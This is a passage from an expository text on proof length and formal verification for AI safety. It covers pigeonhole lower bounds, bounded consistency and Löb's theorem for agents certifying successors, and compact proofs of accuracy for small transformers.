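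Another approach is to use arithmetic in the proof. In the cutting planes system, each line is an inequality such as x11 + x12 + x13 ≥ 1, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A prover can add inequalities, multiply them by positive integers, or divide them and round. For a given hole, let a, b and c each be 1 if a particular pigeon is in it and 0 otherwise. No two pigeons can share the hole, so a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a + b + c ≤ 1. Repeating these steps with more pigeons shows that each hole contains at most one pigeon, so n holes contain at most n. But each of the n + 1 pigeons must be in some hole, which is a contradiction. *Cutting Planes and other proof systems* (Hirsch, 2026) gives short proofs of the principle in both cutting planes and extended Frege, which is a Frege system with the extension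 rule added.

Ordinary Frege systems, the textbook style of propositional logic, allow any formula as a line but have no extension rule. A prover could copy Cook's argument into a Frege system by writing every abbreviation out in full, but each definition contains three variables from the round before, so the formulas triple in size each round and reach about 3^n symbols. For some years, the pigeonhole principle therefore looked like evidence that Frege systems are exponentially weaker than extended Frege systems.

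Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that the principle has polynomial-size proofs in Frege systems, the standard textbook systems for propositional logic. Buss's proof counts, in binary, how many holes the first pigeon occupies, then the first two pigeons, and so on. If no two pigeons share a hole, the count goes up by at least one with every pigeon, so n + 1 pigeons occupy at least n + 1 holes, but there are only n. Ordinary binary addition would make the formulas too long, because a carry can depend on all the digits before it. Buss instead used carry-save addition, a technique from circuit design that postpones the carries until the end.

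| Proof system | What a line can be | Length of a pigeonhole proof | Does any claim provably need a proof longer than every polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | Exponential | Yes |
| Cutting planes | An inequality | Polynomial | Yes |
| Extended resolution | A clause, with abbreviations | n^4 (Cook), n^3 (Grosof and colleagues, in DRAT) | Nobody knows |
| Frege | Any formula | At most about n^20 (Buss) | Nobody knows |
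| Extended Frege | Any formula, with abbreviations | At most about n^7 (Buss, after Cook and Reckhow) | Nobody knows |

A proof of polynomial length can still be too long to use. For 100 holes, Buss's bound of n^20 is 10^40, which is more than 2^100. Buss did not try to find the best exponent, so much shorter Frege proofs may exist.

The length of a claim's proof therefore depends on the proof system. Small differences between systems hardly matter. Buss notes that a proof in one Frege system can be translated into any other with only polynomial growth, whichever textbook axioms the systems use. But adding the extension rule to resolution can make proofs much shorter, with almost no extra work for the checker, which only has to confirm that each new variable is new and that its definition has the right form.

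The prover has to do more work instead, because it must find a useful definition among endlessly many useless ones. Grosof and colleagues constructed their short proof by hand, and they found that automated methods beat even Cook's decades-old proof only for large n. A designer who trusts the checker and not the prover should probably welcome this trade, because it moves work to the stronger party and adds very little to the trusted base.

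### Systems with no known lower bound

Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP equals coNP. Proving that NP and coNP differ therefore means proving that every proof system needs long proofs for some tautologies. Theorems like Haken's, which prove this for a single system, are steps towards that goal. Researchers started with the weakest systems and have made limited progress towards stronger ones.

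Researchers have proved exponential lower bounds on proof length for resolution, for cutting planes, and for Frege systems whose formulas can have only a fixed number of nested layers of "and" and "or". The next step is to add a connective that counts remainders to these limited Frege systems, such as one that is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (Krajíček, 2026) describes more than thirty years of attempts to prove lower bounds for the extended systems.

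AI-assisted work made progress on this problem in the autumn of 2026. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, proved such a bound for a version of resolution whose lines can include statements such as "an odd number of x, y and z are true". The bit pigeonhole principle writes each pigeon's hole as a binary number. Pang then adapted Braun's method to the limited Frege systems with remainders. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, used Pang's result to prove a lower bound for formulas with two layers. Conneryd says the ideas for the proofs came mainly from ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol.

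Conneryd's bound applies to randomly generated formulas and grows only slightly faster than any polynomial, at about n^√(log n) at best. Conneryd also shows that these formulas are not hard enough for Pang's method to give a bound for three or more layers, which leaves that case open.

Nobody has proved a lower bound on proof length that grows faster than any polynomial for any claims in unrestricted Frege systems, and *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) still calls this a major open problem. No such bound is known for extended Frege systems either, or for ZFC, the axioms in the suggester-verifier example, when the claims are formulas in true-or-false variables. Any extended Frege proof can be converted into a ZFC proof with only polynomial growth in length, so such a lower bound for ZFC would also give one for extended Frege.

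### Proofs that fill a data centre

The longest proofs anyone has produced have no known lower bound on their length either. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Pythagorean triples problem by showing that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² the same colour. Solving the problem took about two days on a cluster of 800 processor cores, or roughly 4 CPU years, and checking the proof took about as long. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and Heule's later proof for Schur number five is larger.

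Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version of the triples proof, which contains enough information for another computer to regenerate the 200-terabyte proof and then check it. This makes the proof much easier to store and send, but whoever receives it has to redo part of the solver's work. As with the rewriting of the Schur proof, an untrusted machine could do that part, but the checker would still have to read the full proof.

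Nobody knows whether these proofs need to be so long. DRAT lets a proof introduce abbreviations, as extended resolution does, so a new definition could in principle replace terabytes of case analysis. Haken's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers neither these formulas nor this proof system. The sizes are those of the shortest proofs that people and solvers have found so far.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

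Haken's theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Many other lower bounds in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption about 3-SAT that was refuted in October 2026. Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity that the hypothesis implied, for example, that no method of finding k mutual friends in a large network could be much faster than checking every group of k people. The refutation removes this support for the lower bounds, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

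Many bounds derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, which is also unproven, no algorithm solves every formula of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Brunner and colleagues show that a typical bound derived from ETH also follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

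The record of a run can also serve as a proof, of less than exponential length, that a formula has no solution, which is the more interesting consequence for safety proofs. This works because the algorithms are deterministic, whereas a randomised search that found no solution might have missed one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes its algorithm as deterministic, and Szeider confirms that OpenAI's is too. Both algorithms also count the solutions, so a formula without any gets a count of zero.

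The checker has to accept that the algorithm is correct. Both companies have proved this in Lean, so what is added to the trusted base is a theorem that a small program can check.

These records cannot simply be resolution proofs in another form. Nordström and de Rezende cite formulas of size N for which every resolution proof has at least 2^(cN) steps, for some constant c > 0. Some of these formulas have clauses of a fixed length, and the new algorithms solve those in less than 2^(cN) time once N is large enough. In theory, then, the new algorithms are eventually faster on them than any solver that relies only on resolution.

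In practice they will not. If the unstated constant in the exponent were 1, OpenAI's bound for a million variables would be about 2^967,000 steps, against 2^1,000,000 for exhaustive search. The improved bound in Strassle's *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) would reduce this to about 2^224,000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow writes on the Computational Complexity blog that the new approach "will never beat" CDCL.

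Strassle's main result is about how long it takes to find proofs. If a simple machine can check a proof in t steps, a naive search for that proof takes time exponential in t. The new algorithms reduce this to about 2 to the power t·log log t/√(log t), up to a constant in the exponent. The speedup applies to any proof that can be checked mechanically, including a safety proof, but it only helps at the same impractically large sizes.

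### From hard formulas to safety claims

None of these theorems shows that a safety claim of practical interest lacks a short proof. Each lower bound applies to one proof system and an infinite family of formulas chosen because they are hard. Conneryd's formulas are random, unlike a well-designed laboratory or chip. Hardness results for checking neural networks are also about the worst case, and don't show how hard any particular network is to check.

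The pigeonhole principle could easily come up in a safety argument. Suppose a laboratory has three fume hoods, and a scheduler must never start four reactions at once if each needs its own hood. A proof that a schedule is impossible may have to show that four reactions do not fit in three hoods. Any checker can verify this, but with thousands of machines and jobs, a checker limited to resolution could face a proof too long to read, even though the claim is still obvious. Giving the checker the extension rule or some arithmetic solves this problem.

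Lower bounds on proof length could also help a designer judge a prover that returns no proof and reports that every proof is too long. In resolution, a theorem like Haken's could sometimes confirm the report. Nobody has a theorem that could do this for ZFC proofs of claims in true-or-false variables, so in that case the designer would have to rely on the prover's report.

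## Certifying a stronger reasoner's proofs up to a fixed length

An agent that hands control to a successor would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but the Löbian obstacle prevents this. However, no real successor reads proofs of unlimited length. At a billion symbols a second, a checker can read about 3 × 10^17 symbols in ten years, so a guarantee for proofs up to that length would cover ten years of work. The computation needed for such a guarantee depends on how long its own proof has to be.

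Let Con(T, n) be the statement "the proof system T cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer", and let Con(T) be the same statement without the length limit. Logicians call Con(T, n) a bounded consistency statement.

For many safety claims, knowing that T is consistent is nearly as good as knowing that what it proves is true. Suppose T proves "no circumstances lead from this action to harm" in k symbols, but the claim is false in the world model. Then some circumstances do lead to harm, and T can prove this by working through the simulation in, say, m symbols. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction of slightly more than k + m symbols. If Con(T, n) holds for some n above that length, no such contradiction exists, so the safety claim must be true.

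### Why each bounded statement has a proof

If T is consistent, Gödel's second theorem stops it from proving Con(T), but T can still prove Con(T, n) for any particular n, because there are only finitely many texts to rule out. In a two-symbol code, about 2^(n+1) texts have at most n symbols, and a proof of Con(T, n) can check each one and show that it is not a proof of "0 = 1". That proof has more than 2^n symbols, which is too many for any computer even at n = 100.

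So T proves Con(T, 1), Con(T, 2) and so on, each with a separate proof, whereas Con(T) covers every length at once. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) shows that a strong enough T also proves the general statement "for every n, T has a proof of Con(T, n)", because T is either inconsistent and proves everything, or consistent, in which case the exhaustive check works. T still cannot get from that statement to "for every n, Con(T, n)", which is the same step that the agent could not take with its successor.

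### Shorter proofs and their limits

In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(T, n) of length polynomial in n. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that many systems do, including Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.

Pudlák argues that every line of a short proof is true, rather than inspecting the texts one by one: the axioms are true, and each rule leads from true statements to true statements. Since "0 = 1" is not true, it never appears as a line. This argument needs a formula that expresses "this sentence is true", and no formula of T can do that for all of T's sentences. But as Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof of n symbols can't contain very complex ones. The definition gets longer as n grows, but only polynomially. Because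 each larger n needs a new definition, the argument never becomes a single proof that covers every n.

Friedman had already found a lower bound, using a finite version of Gödel's argument. The argument uses a sentence D that means "D has no proof in T with m symbols or fewer". If D had such a proof, T could verify it line by line and so prove "D has a proof with m symbols or fewer", which contradicts D. This contradiction would take roughly h(m) symbols, where h(m) is the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of m symbols in T. So if T has no contradiction that short, D is true and all its proofs have more than m symbols. T can prove this in a few lines, which gives a short derivation of D from Con(T, h(m)). If Con(T, h(m)) had a proof much shorter than m symbols, adding this derivation would give a proof of D with fewer than m symbols, which is impossible because all proofs of D are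 longer than that.

The strength of the bound depends on h. In the mailing-list post *Goedel's Second*, Friedman (2017) recalls that in 1979 he took h(m) to be m² and applied h twice, which gave a minimum length of about n^(1/4). His reworked argument applies h once and gives n^(1/2). He adds that h(m) is probably much closer to m, perhaps with a logarithmic factor.

Pudlák had improved both bounds in 1987. For systems with a finite list of axioms and a rule that lets a proof name an object after showing that it exists, the length is at least of order n/(log n)² and at most of order n. The upper bound holds because any n-symbol proof of a contradiction has a counterpart whose formulas nest only about √n deep, and a truth definition for depth d takes about d² symbols. The total is therefore about (√n)² = n.

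A system can therefore certify its own proofs of up to n symbols with a proof not much longer than n symbols, apart from an unknown constant. For Peano arithmetic and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which have infinitely many axioms, Pudlák states only that the length is polynomial in n. If n is one billion, a checker that reads a billion symbols a second would read a proof of n symbols in one second, but would need about 32 years if the length were n². Friedman writes that hard numbers for formal systems close to actual mathematical practice are still unclear.

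### Agents that search only up to a limit

Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to an agent that only looks for proofs up to some length.

Critch's example is FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs can read each other's code. FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

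When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to run to the limit and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Suppose T proves, for all k at once:

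if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, and Critch expects any growth faster than log k to be enough for practical proof systems. FairBot meets the condition with f(k) = k, because its code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of p(k) within its limit.

The proof uses a sentence S(k) that means "if S(k) has a short proof, then p(k)", where "short" means a length between log k and f(k):

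1. Suppose S(k) has a short proof. T can verify that proof, so T also proves "S(k) has a short proof".
2. S(k) and "S(k) has a short proof" together give p(k). The whole derivation fits within f(k) characters.
3. By the assumption about p, a proof of that length means that p(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S(k) has a short proof, then p(k). But that is exactly S(k), so T has proved S(k).
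5. This proof covers all large k at once. Applying it to a particular k only takes enough extra characters to write k down, about log k, so S(k) does have a short proof. By step 4, p(k) follows.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and that each searches further when its opponent's code is longer. "Limited" refers only to the length of proofs, and trying every text of k characters still takes exponential time. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel considered it quite possible that a machine could decide, in time proportional to n or n², whether a proof of n symbols exists. If a machine could do this, P would equal NP. Buss (2021) discusses the letter in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*.

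The theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its successor. Let p(k) be "0 = 1" for every k. If T could prove, for all limits k at once, that no proof of at most k characters ends in a contradiction, the theorem would make T prove "0 = 1". The agent has to choose a definite limit n, such as a billion, and then do the work of proving Con(T, n).

The extra proof length may also compound over a chain of successors. Suppose that certifying proofs up to n symbols takes a proof of 10n symbols. An agent with a limit of a billion symbols can then certify a successor with a limit of 100 million, which can certify one with a limit of 10 million. Letting an agent exceed its limit for the certifying proof doesn't help, because the previous certificate wouldn't cover that proof. Pudlák's lower bound allows certificates slightly shorter than n, which would avoid this shrinkage, but his known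 proofs don't guarantee them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) tries to avoid the obstacle by changing the logic in which the agent reasons, but leaves open whether such agents would cooperate as Critch's do.

### One more axiom

Certification proofs become much shorter if the checker accepts Con(T) as an additional axiom. Con(T) is the statement that Con(T, n) holds for every n, so the proof only has to substitute the specific value of n. Its length is of order log n, roughly the number of digits in n.

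Ignoring constants, these are the lengths for n equal to one billion:

| Method | Order of length | Symbols | Time to check at a billion symbols a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every text, in T | 2^n | A number with 301 million digits | Impossible |
| Pudlák's upper bound, in T | n | 1 billion | 1 second |
| Pudlák's lower bound, in T | n/(log n)² | 1.1 million | 1 millisecond |
| Put n into the axiom Con(T) | log n | 30 | 30 nanoseconds |

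The extra axiom, Con(T), is a convenience when n is a billion, since T's own proof might still be readable. It becomes essential when n is 2^1000, because a proof from Con(T) needs about 1,000 symbols, while any proof in T needs around 10^295.

Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. It compares levels of arithmetic. The first level has axioms about whole numbers, the next adds axioms about sets of whole numbers, the next adds axioms about sets of those sets, and so on. Each higher level proves some theorems of the level below in far fewer steps. The number of steps these theorems need at the lower level can't be bounded by any computable function of the number they need at the higher level. Gödel never published a proof. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave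 the first publicly known proof of the original claim.

If proof length is measured in symbols, almost any new axiom shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount, as Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971. Pudlák gives their short argument. Suppose a new axiom A, which T does not already prove, shortened proofs by at most a computable amount. For any statement X, "A or X" has a very short proof from A. So if T alone proves "A or X", T has a proof of it below some length that a program can calculate, and the program can search all proofs up to that length. But T proves "A or X" exactly when X follows from T together with "not A". The program could therefore decide which statements follow from T and "not A", and no program can do that for systems that contain basic arithmetic.

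A checker that accepts a stronger axiom can therefore verify some statements whose proofs would otherwise be too long to check. The change to the checker is tiny, but the trusted base now includes the axiom. Con(T) is a small addition, because anyone who acts on T's theorems presumably already believes that T is consistent. The risk is greater if the untrusted prover can suggest axioms. One axiom that contradicts T makes every statement provable, including "this action is safe", and the contradiction may be hard to find. People should choose the axioms before the prover submits anything.

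The theorems guarantee that some statements get shorter proofs, but they don't show that a particular safety proof would get shorter. The known examples are mostly statements about proofs. Pudlák notes that logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

T can also prove, in about log n symbols, that a proof of Con(T, n) exists, without giving that proof. A prover could offer this short proof instead of the long one. To accept it, the checker would have to assume that whenever T proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist, and T cannot prove that about itself either.

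### When the prover's system is stronger than the checker's

So far the checker and the prover have used the same system. Now suppose the checker trusts only T, while the prover reasons in a stronger system U, which is T plus the axiom Con(T). The checker could ask for a proof in T of Con(U, n), then accept proofs in U of up to n symbols.

If U is consistent, such a proof exists, because T can again go through every text. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial-length proofs exist. If the shortest proofs grew as 2^n, a proof of a billion symbols would certify proofs in U of only up to about 30 symbols. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes the same difficulty for someone who trusts only a weak system and wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the conjectured lower bounds are right, any proof this person could read would rule out only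 contradictions much shorter than the proof.

Certifying a stronger reasoner therefore seems to take much longer proofs than certifying an equal, although this is unproven and has exceptions. Pavel Hrubeš constructed true statements that T cannot prove, but when one is added to T as an axiom, T has polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged system's bounded consistency. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a less artificial case, in which Peano arithmetic gains a weakened form of its own consistency as an axiom. Pudlák's conjecture covers stronger systems that prove the full Con(T). He writes that the conjecture must be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

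A proof system for tautologies is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. If an optimal system existed, designers could fix the checker's rules once and worry little about which axioms to accept, because refusing stronger rules would make the shortest proofs at most polynomially longer.

Nobody knows whether an optimal proof system exists. In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed that one exists exactly when some consistent theory has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, n) for every consistent theory S. The theories must contain some basic arithmetic and have axioms that a program can recognise quickly. If NP equals coNP, some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies and is therefore optimal. A proof that no optimal system exists would therefore also show that NP and coNP differ.

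Most researchers expect that no optimal proof system exists. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) still treated this as a conjecture in October 2026 and restated it using Busy Beaver numbers. The k-th Busy Beaver number is the longest running time of any program of size k that eventually stops. A program can search a theory for contradictions and stop if it finds one. If it is still running after the Busy Beaver time for its size, it will never stop, so the theory is consistent. An axiom that gives a large enough Busy Beaver number therefore settles the theory's consistency. Monroe proved that no optimal system exists if and only if every sound theory of the relevant kind lacks, for all large enough k, polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of a simple arithmetic with an axiom giving the k-th Busy Beaver number. If so, every fixed checker lacks polynomial-length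 proofs of some consistency statements that adding a true axiom would provide, but no algorithm can produce all of those axioms.

### A limit from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) claims a more direct limit on safety checking. Hasan represents one decision by an AI as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy the output should follow. P(x) means that the output follows the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million.

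By Hasan's theorem, every sound proof system T has a threshold such that T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any n above it. Suppose T did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could search T's proofs until it found one for a given n, then print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus n, which takes about log n symbols to write. So for large n, x has a program much shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

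This proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on P. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, and adding "and P(x)" to a statement that T cannot prove does not make it provable. The paper then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant decisions above any given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not that x is complex.

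For example, suppose x contains a million random bits of camera data, a chosen speed of 30 km/h and the policy "never exceed 50 km/h". T cannot prove that x is complex, but it can prove that 30 is less than 50. More generally, if some program can always decide whether a decision follows the policy, T can prove every true P(x) by recording a run of that program. If no program can decide it, as with "this software never causes harm, however long it runs", T misses some true cases because of Gödel's incompleteness, regardless of how complex the camera data is.

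Hasan concludes that designers should stop trying to characterise all valid behaviour and should require each decision to come with its own proof. But the paper already defines a verifier as a program that receives a statement and a proof and checks the proof in T. The verifier could therefore already certify any x for which P(x) has a proof in T, and for any other x the AI has no proof to attach. Compressing the proof with cryptography doesn't change which statements have proofs. A stronger fixed system would prove more statements than T, but would still leave some true ones unproved. Requiring a proof with each decision is still useful because it spares the checker the search and lets one safe action go ahead without a proof about all the others. These benefits come from reducing the work needed and don't depend on the theorem.

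## A one-layer transformer: shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

When a neural network makes an AI's decisions, a single proof about the network could cover all of them. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. No programmer chose the weights, so a prover has no programmer's argument to turn into a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure how the length of a proof about a network trades off against the strength of its guarantee.

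Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks are transformers, the type behind current language models, but each has only one layer. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers then compared 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some number.

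### A calculation as a proof

Each of these proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that a program C, given any weights, outputs a number no higher than the accuracy of the network with those weights. The second is the record of running C on a particular network's weights. If C outputs 0.95, that network is right at least 95% of the time. The theorem is much shorter than the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues estimate a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations C performs.

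A checker verifies the theorem once and then repeats the calculation for each network, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to check it. Some versions of C have to break a table of numbers into simpler ones. For this step, Gross and colleagues count only the operations that confirm the result, leaving the prover to find it. The checker must also trust that the network in use has the weights the checker analysed. Cryptographic proofs exist for this separate problem.

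The most direct version of C runs the network on every input. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy. At the other extreme, a program that always outputs 0 needs no calculation and guarantees nothing. Here are three strategies, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Time at a billion operations a second | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers the proof has to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
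| Brute force | 2^47 | 39 hours | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 34 milliseconds | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2 milliseconds | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column measures how much of the network's behavior each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as a black box, so it must look up 64 output scores for each of the 2^24 inputs. The shorter proofs look up far fewer numbers because they use an explanation of how the network works.

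### How an explanation shortens the proof

Gross and colleagues got their explanation from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithm a trained network has learned. In these networks, the last position in the sequence gives each of the four numbers a share of attention, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares. For the input 50, 49, 3, 12, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and 23% to 49, so the network answers 50. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder because the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, leaving only 53% for 50. The order of the numbers and a direct path through the network that bypasses attention hardly matter.

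The cubic proof relies on the output being a weighted average. Roughly, if 49 and 3 together could mislead the network, then the more harmful of the two could do so alone. So to cover the input 50, 49, 3, 12, the proof only has to check 50, 49, 49, 12 and 50, 3, 3, 12, along with a few similar sequences. Each of these sequences has at most three different numbers, and there are at most 64^3 (about 262,000) ways to choose them. For each choice, the proof assumes the worst order. Tables shared by all the cases are calculated only once. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

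The guarantee is weaker because the proof counts an input as correct only if the network gets every simplified version right. The networks make about 13,000 mistakes each, on average, while the cubic proof allows for up to about 790,000.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which can mean assuming something impossible. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. When y is 2, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9. But a proof that treats the parts separately adds the lowest value of the first part, 0, which requires y to be 2, to the lowest value of the second, −1, which requires y to be 1, and so can guarantee only −1.

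Moving the average of the second part into the first fixes this. The first part is then 10 for either value of y, and the rest of the second part is never below −1, so the proof guarantees at least 9. This raises the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

Some sub-cubic proofs also replace the table of attention scores with an approximation in which each entry is one number for its row times one number for its column. The approximation is good because this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tends to be higher for networks that the approximation fits more closely. Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, because the shorter proofs leave out more of what the network does.

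### Errors that a proof cannot assume will cancel

A proof has to bound the error from everything the explanation leaves out. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is usually around 10 in magnitude. But it could be 100, and the proof has to allow for that unless it shows why the errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten their proofs further because the shorter proofs would have to assume that small approximation errors combine in the worst possible way. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Calculating the product and then approximating it leaves a small error. Approximating each matrix first takes fewer operations, but the worst-case limit on the error is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Something similar happens with the direct path. One crude way of limiting its error gives a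 guaranteed accuracy of 0.0003%, when guessing at random would give 1.6%. A better method raises the guarantee to 63.3%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors stay small as they pass through a network. If so, better interpretability would not remove this obstacle, because there would often be no short explanation to find.

### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

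Gross and colleagues tried the same strategies on another 604 networks, including some that pick the largest of up to 20 numbers:

| Numbers in the input | Brute force: operations | Cubic: operations | Cubic: guarantee | Sub-cubic: operations | Sub-cubic: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
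| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and room for 1,000 of them has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4699, far too many to check by brute force. The number of operations in the cubic proof grows as v³k², where v is the vocabulary size and k is the number of positions. Here that comes to about 10^20 operations, far fewer than it took to train GPT-3, so the calculation would be feasible. But the theorem behind it holds only for one-layer networks of this kind, and nobody has a comparable theorem for a network with dozens of layers. There is also no formal definition of a correct answer for most of what language models do.

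Even a tight bound of this type is weaker than a safety proof, because it concerns an average over inputs. A network that is provably safe on 95.3% of inputs may be unsafe on the rest, and an attacker can choose which inputs to send.

### Later work on compact proofs

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without lengthening the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also cites 2025 work by Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof of a tight bound.

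In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this step with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If the crosscoder's description is off by at most e before a layer, and the layer can magnify differences by at most a factor K, then the description is off afterwards by at most

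K × e + (new error from this layer).

If every layer could multiply an incoming error by K = 3, an error in the first layer could grow 59,049-fold over the next ten layers. Much of the error that the layers themselves add comes from interactions between features. A proof can stay short if each feature acts separately.

In tests on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the input to a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 80% but made its description of the model about 20% less accurate. The bounds are informative for some single layers, but still not for the full model.

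### Standard verification and why it is hard

Most formal verification of neural networks deals with smaller regions of input. A typical task is to check whether an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A proof that it does covers every image in that region, including any an attacker might choose, but guarantees nothing about other photographs.

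Even deciding whether a bad input exists is hard in the worst case. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, presents a solver for such networks and proves that the problem is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP and that every other problem in NP, including 3-SAT, can be translated into it efficiently.

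The translation from 3-SAT is short. Let each input of the network stand for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "x1 or not x2 or x3", add a neuron that calculates

ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3).

It outputs 1 when the condition fails (x1 and x3 are 0 and x2 is 1) and 0 for the other true-or-false values. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, two more neurons per variable calculate ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input is "bad" if all these outputs are 0, so a bad input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

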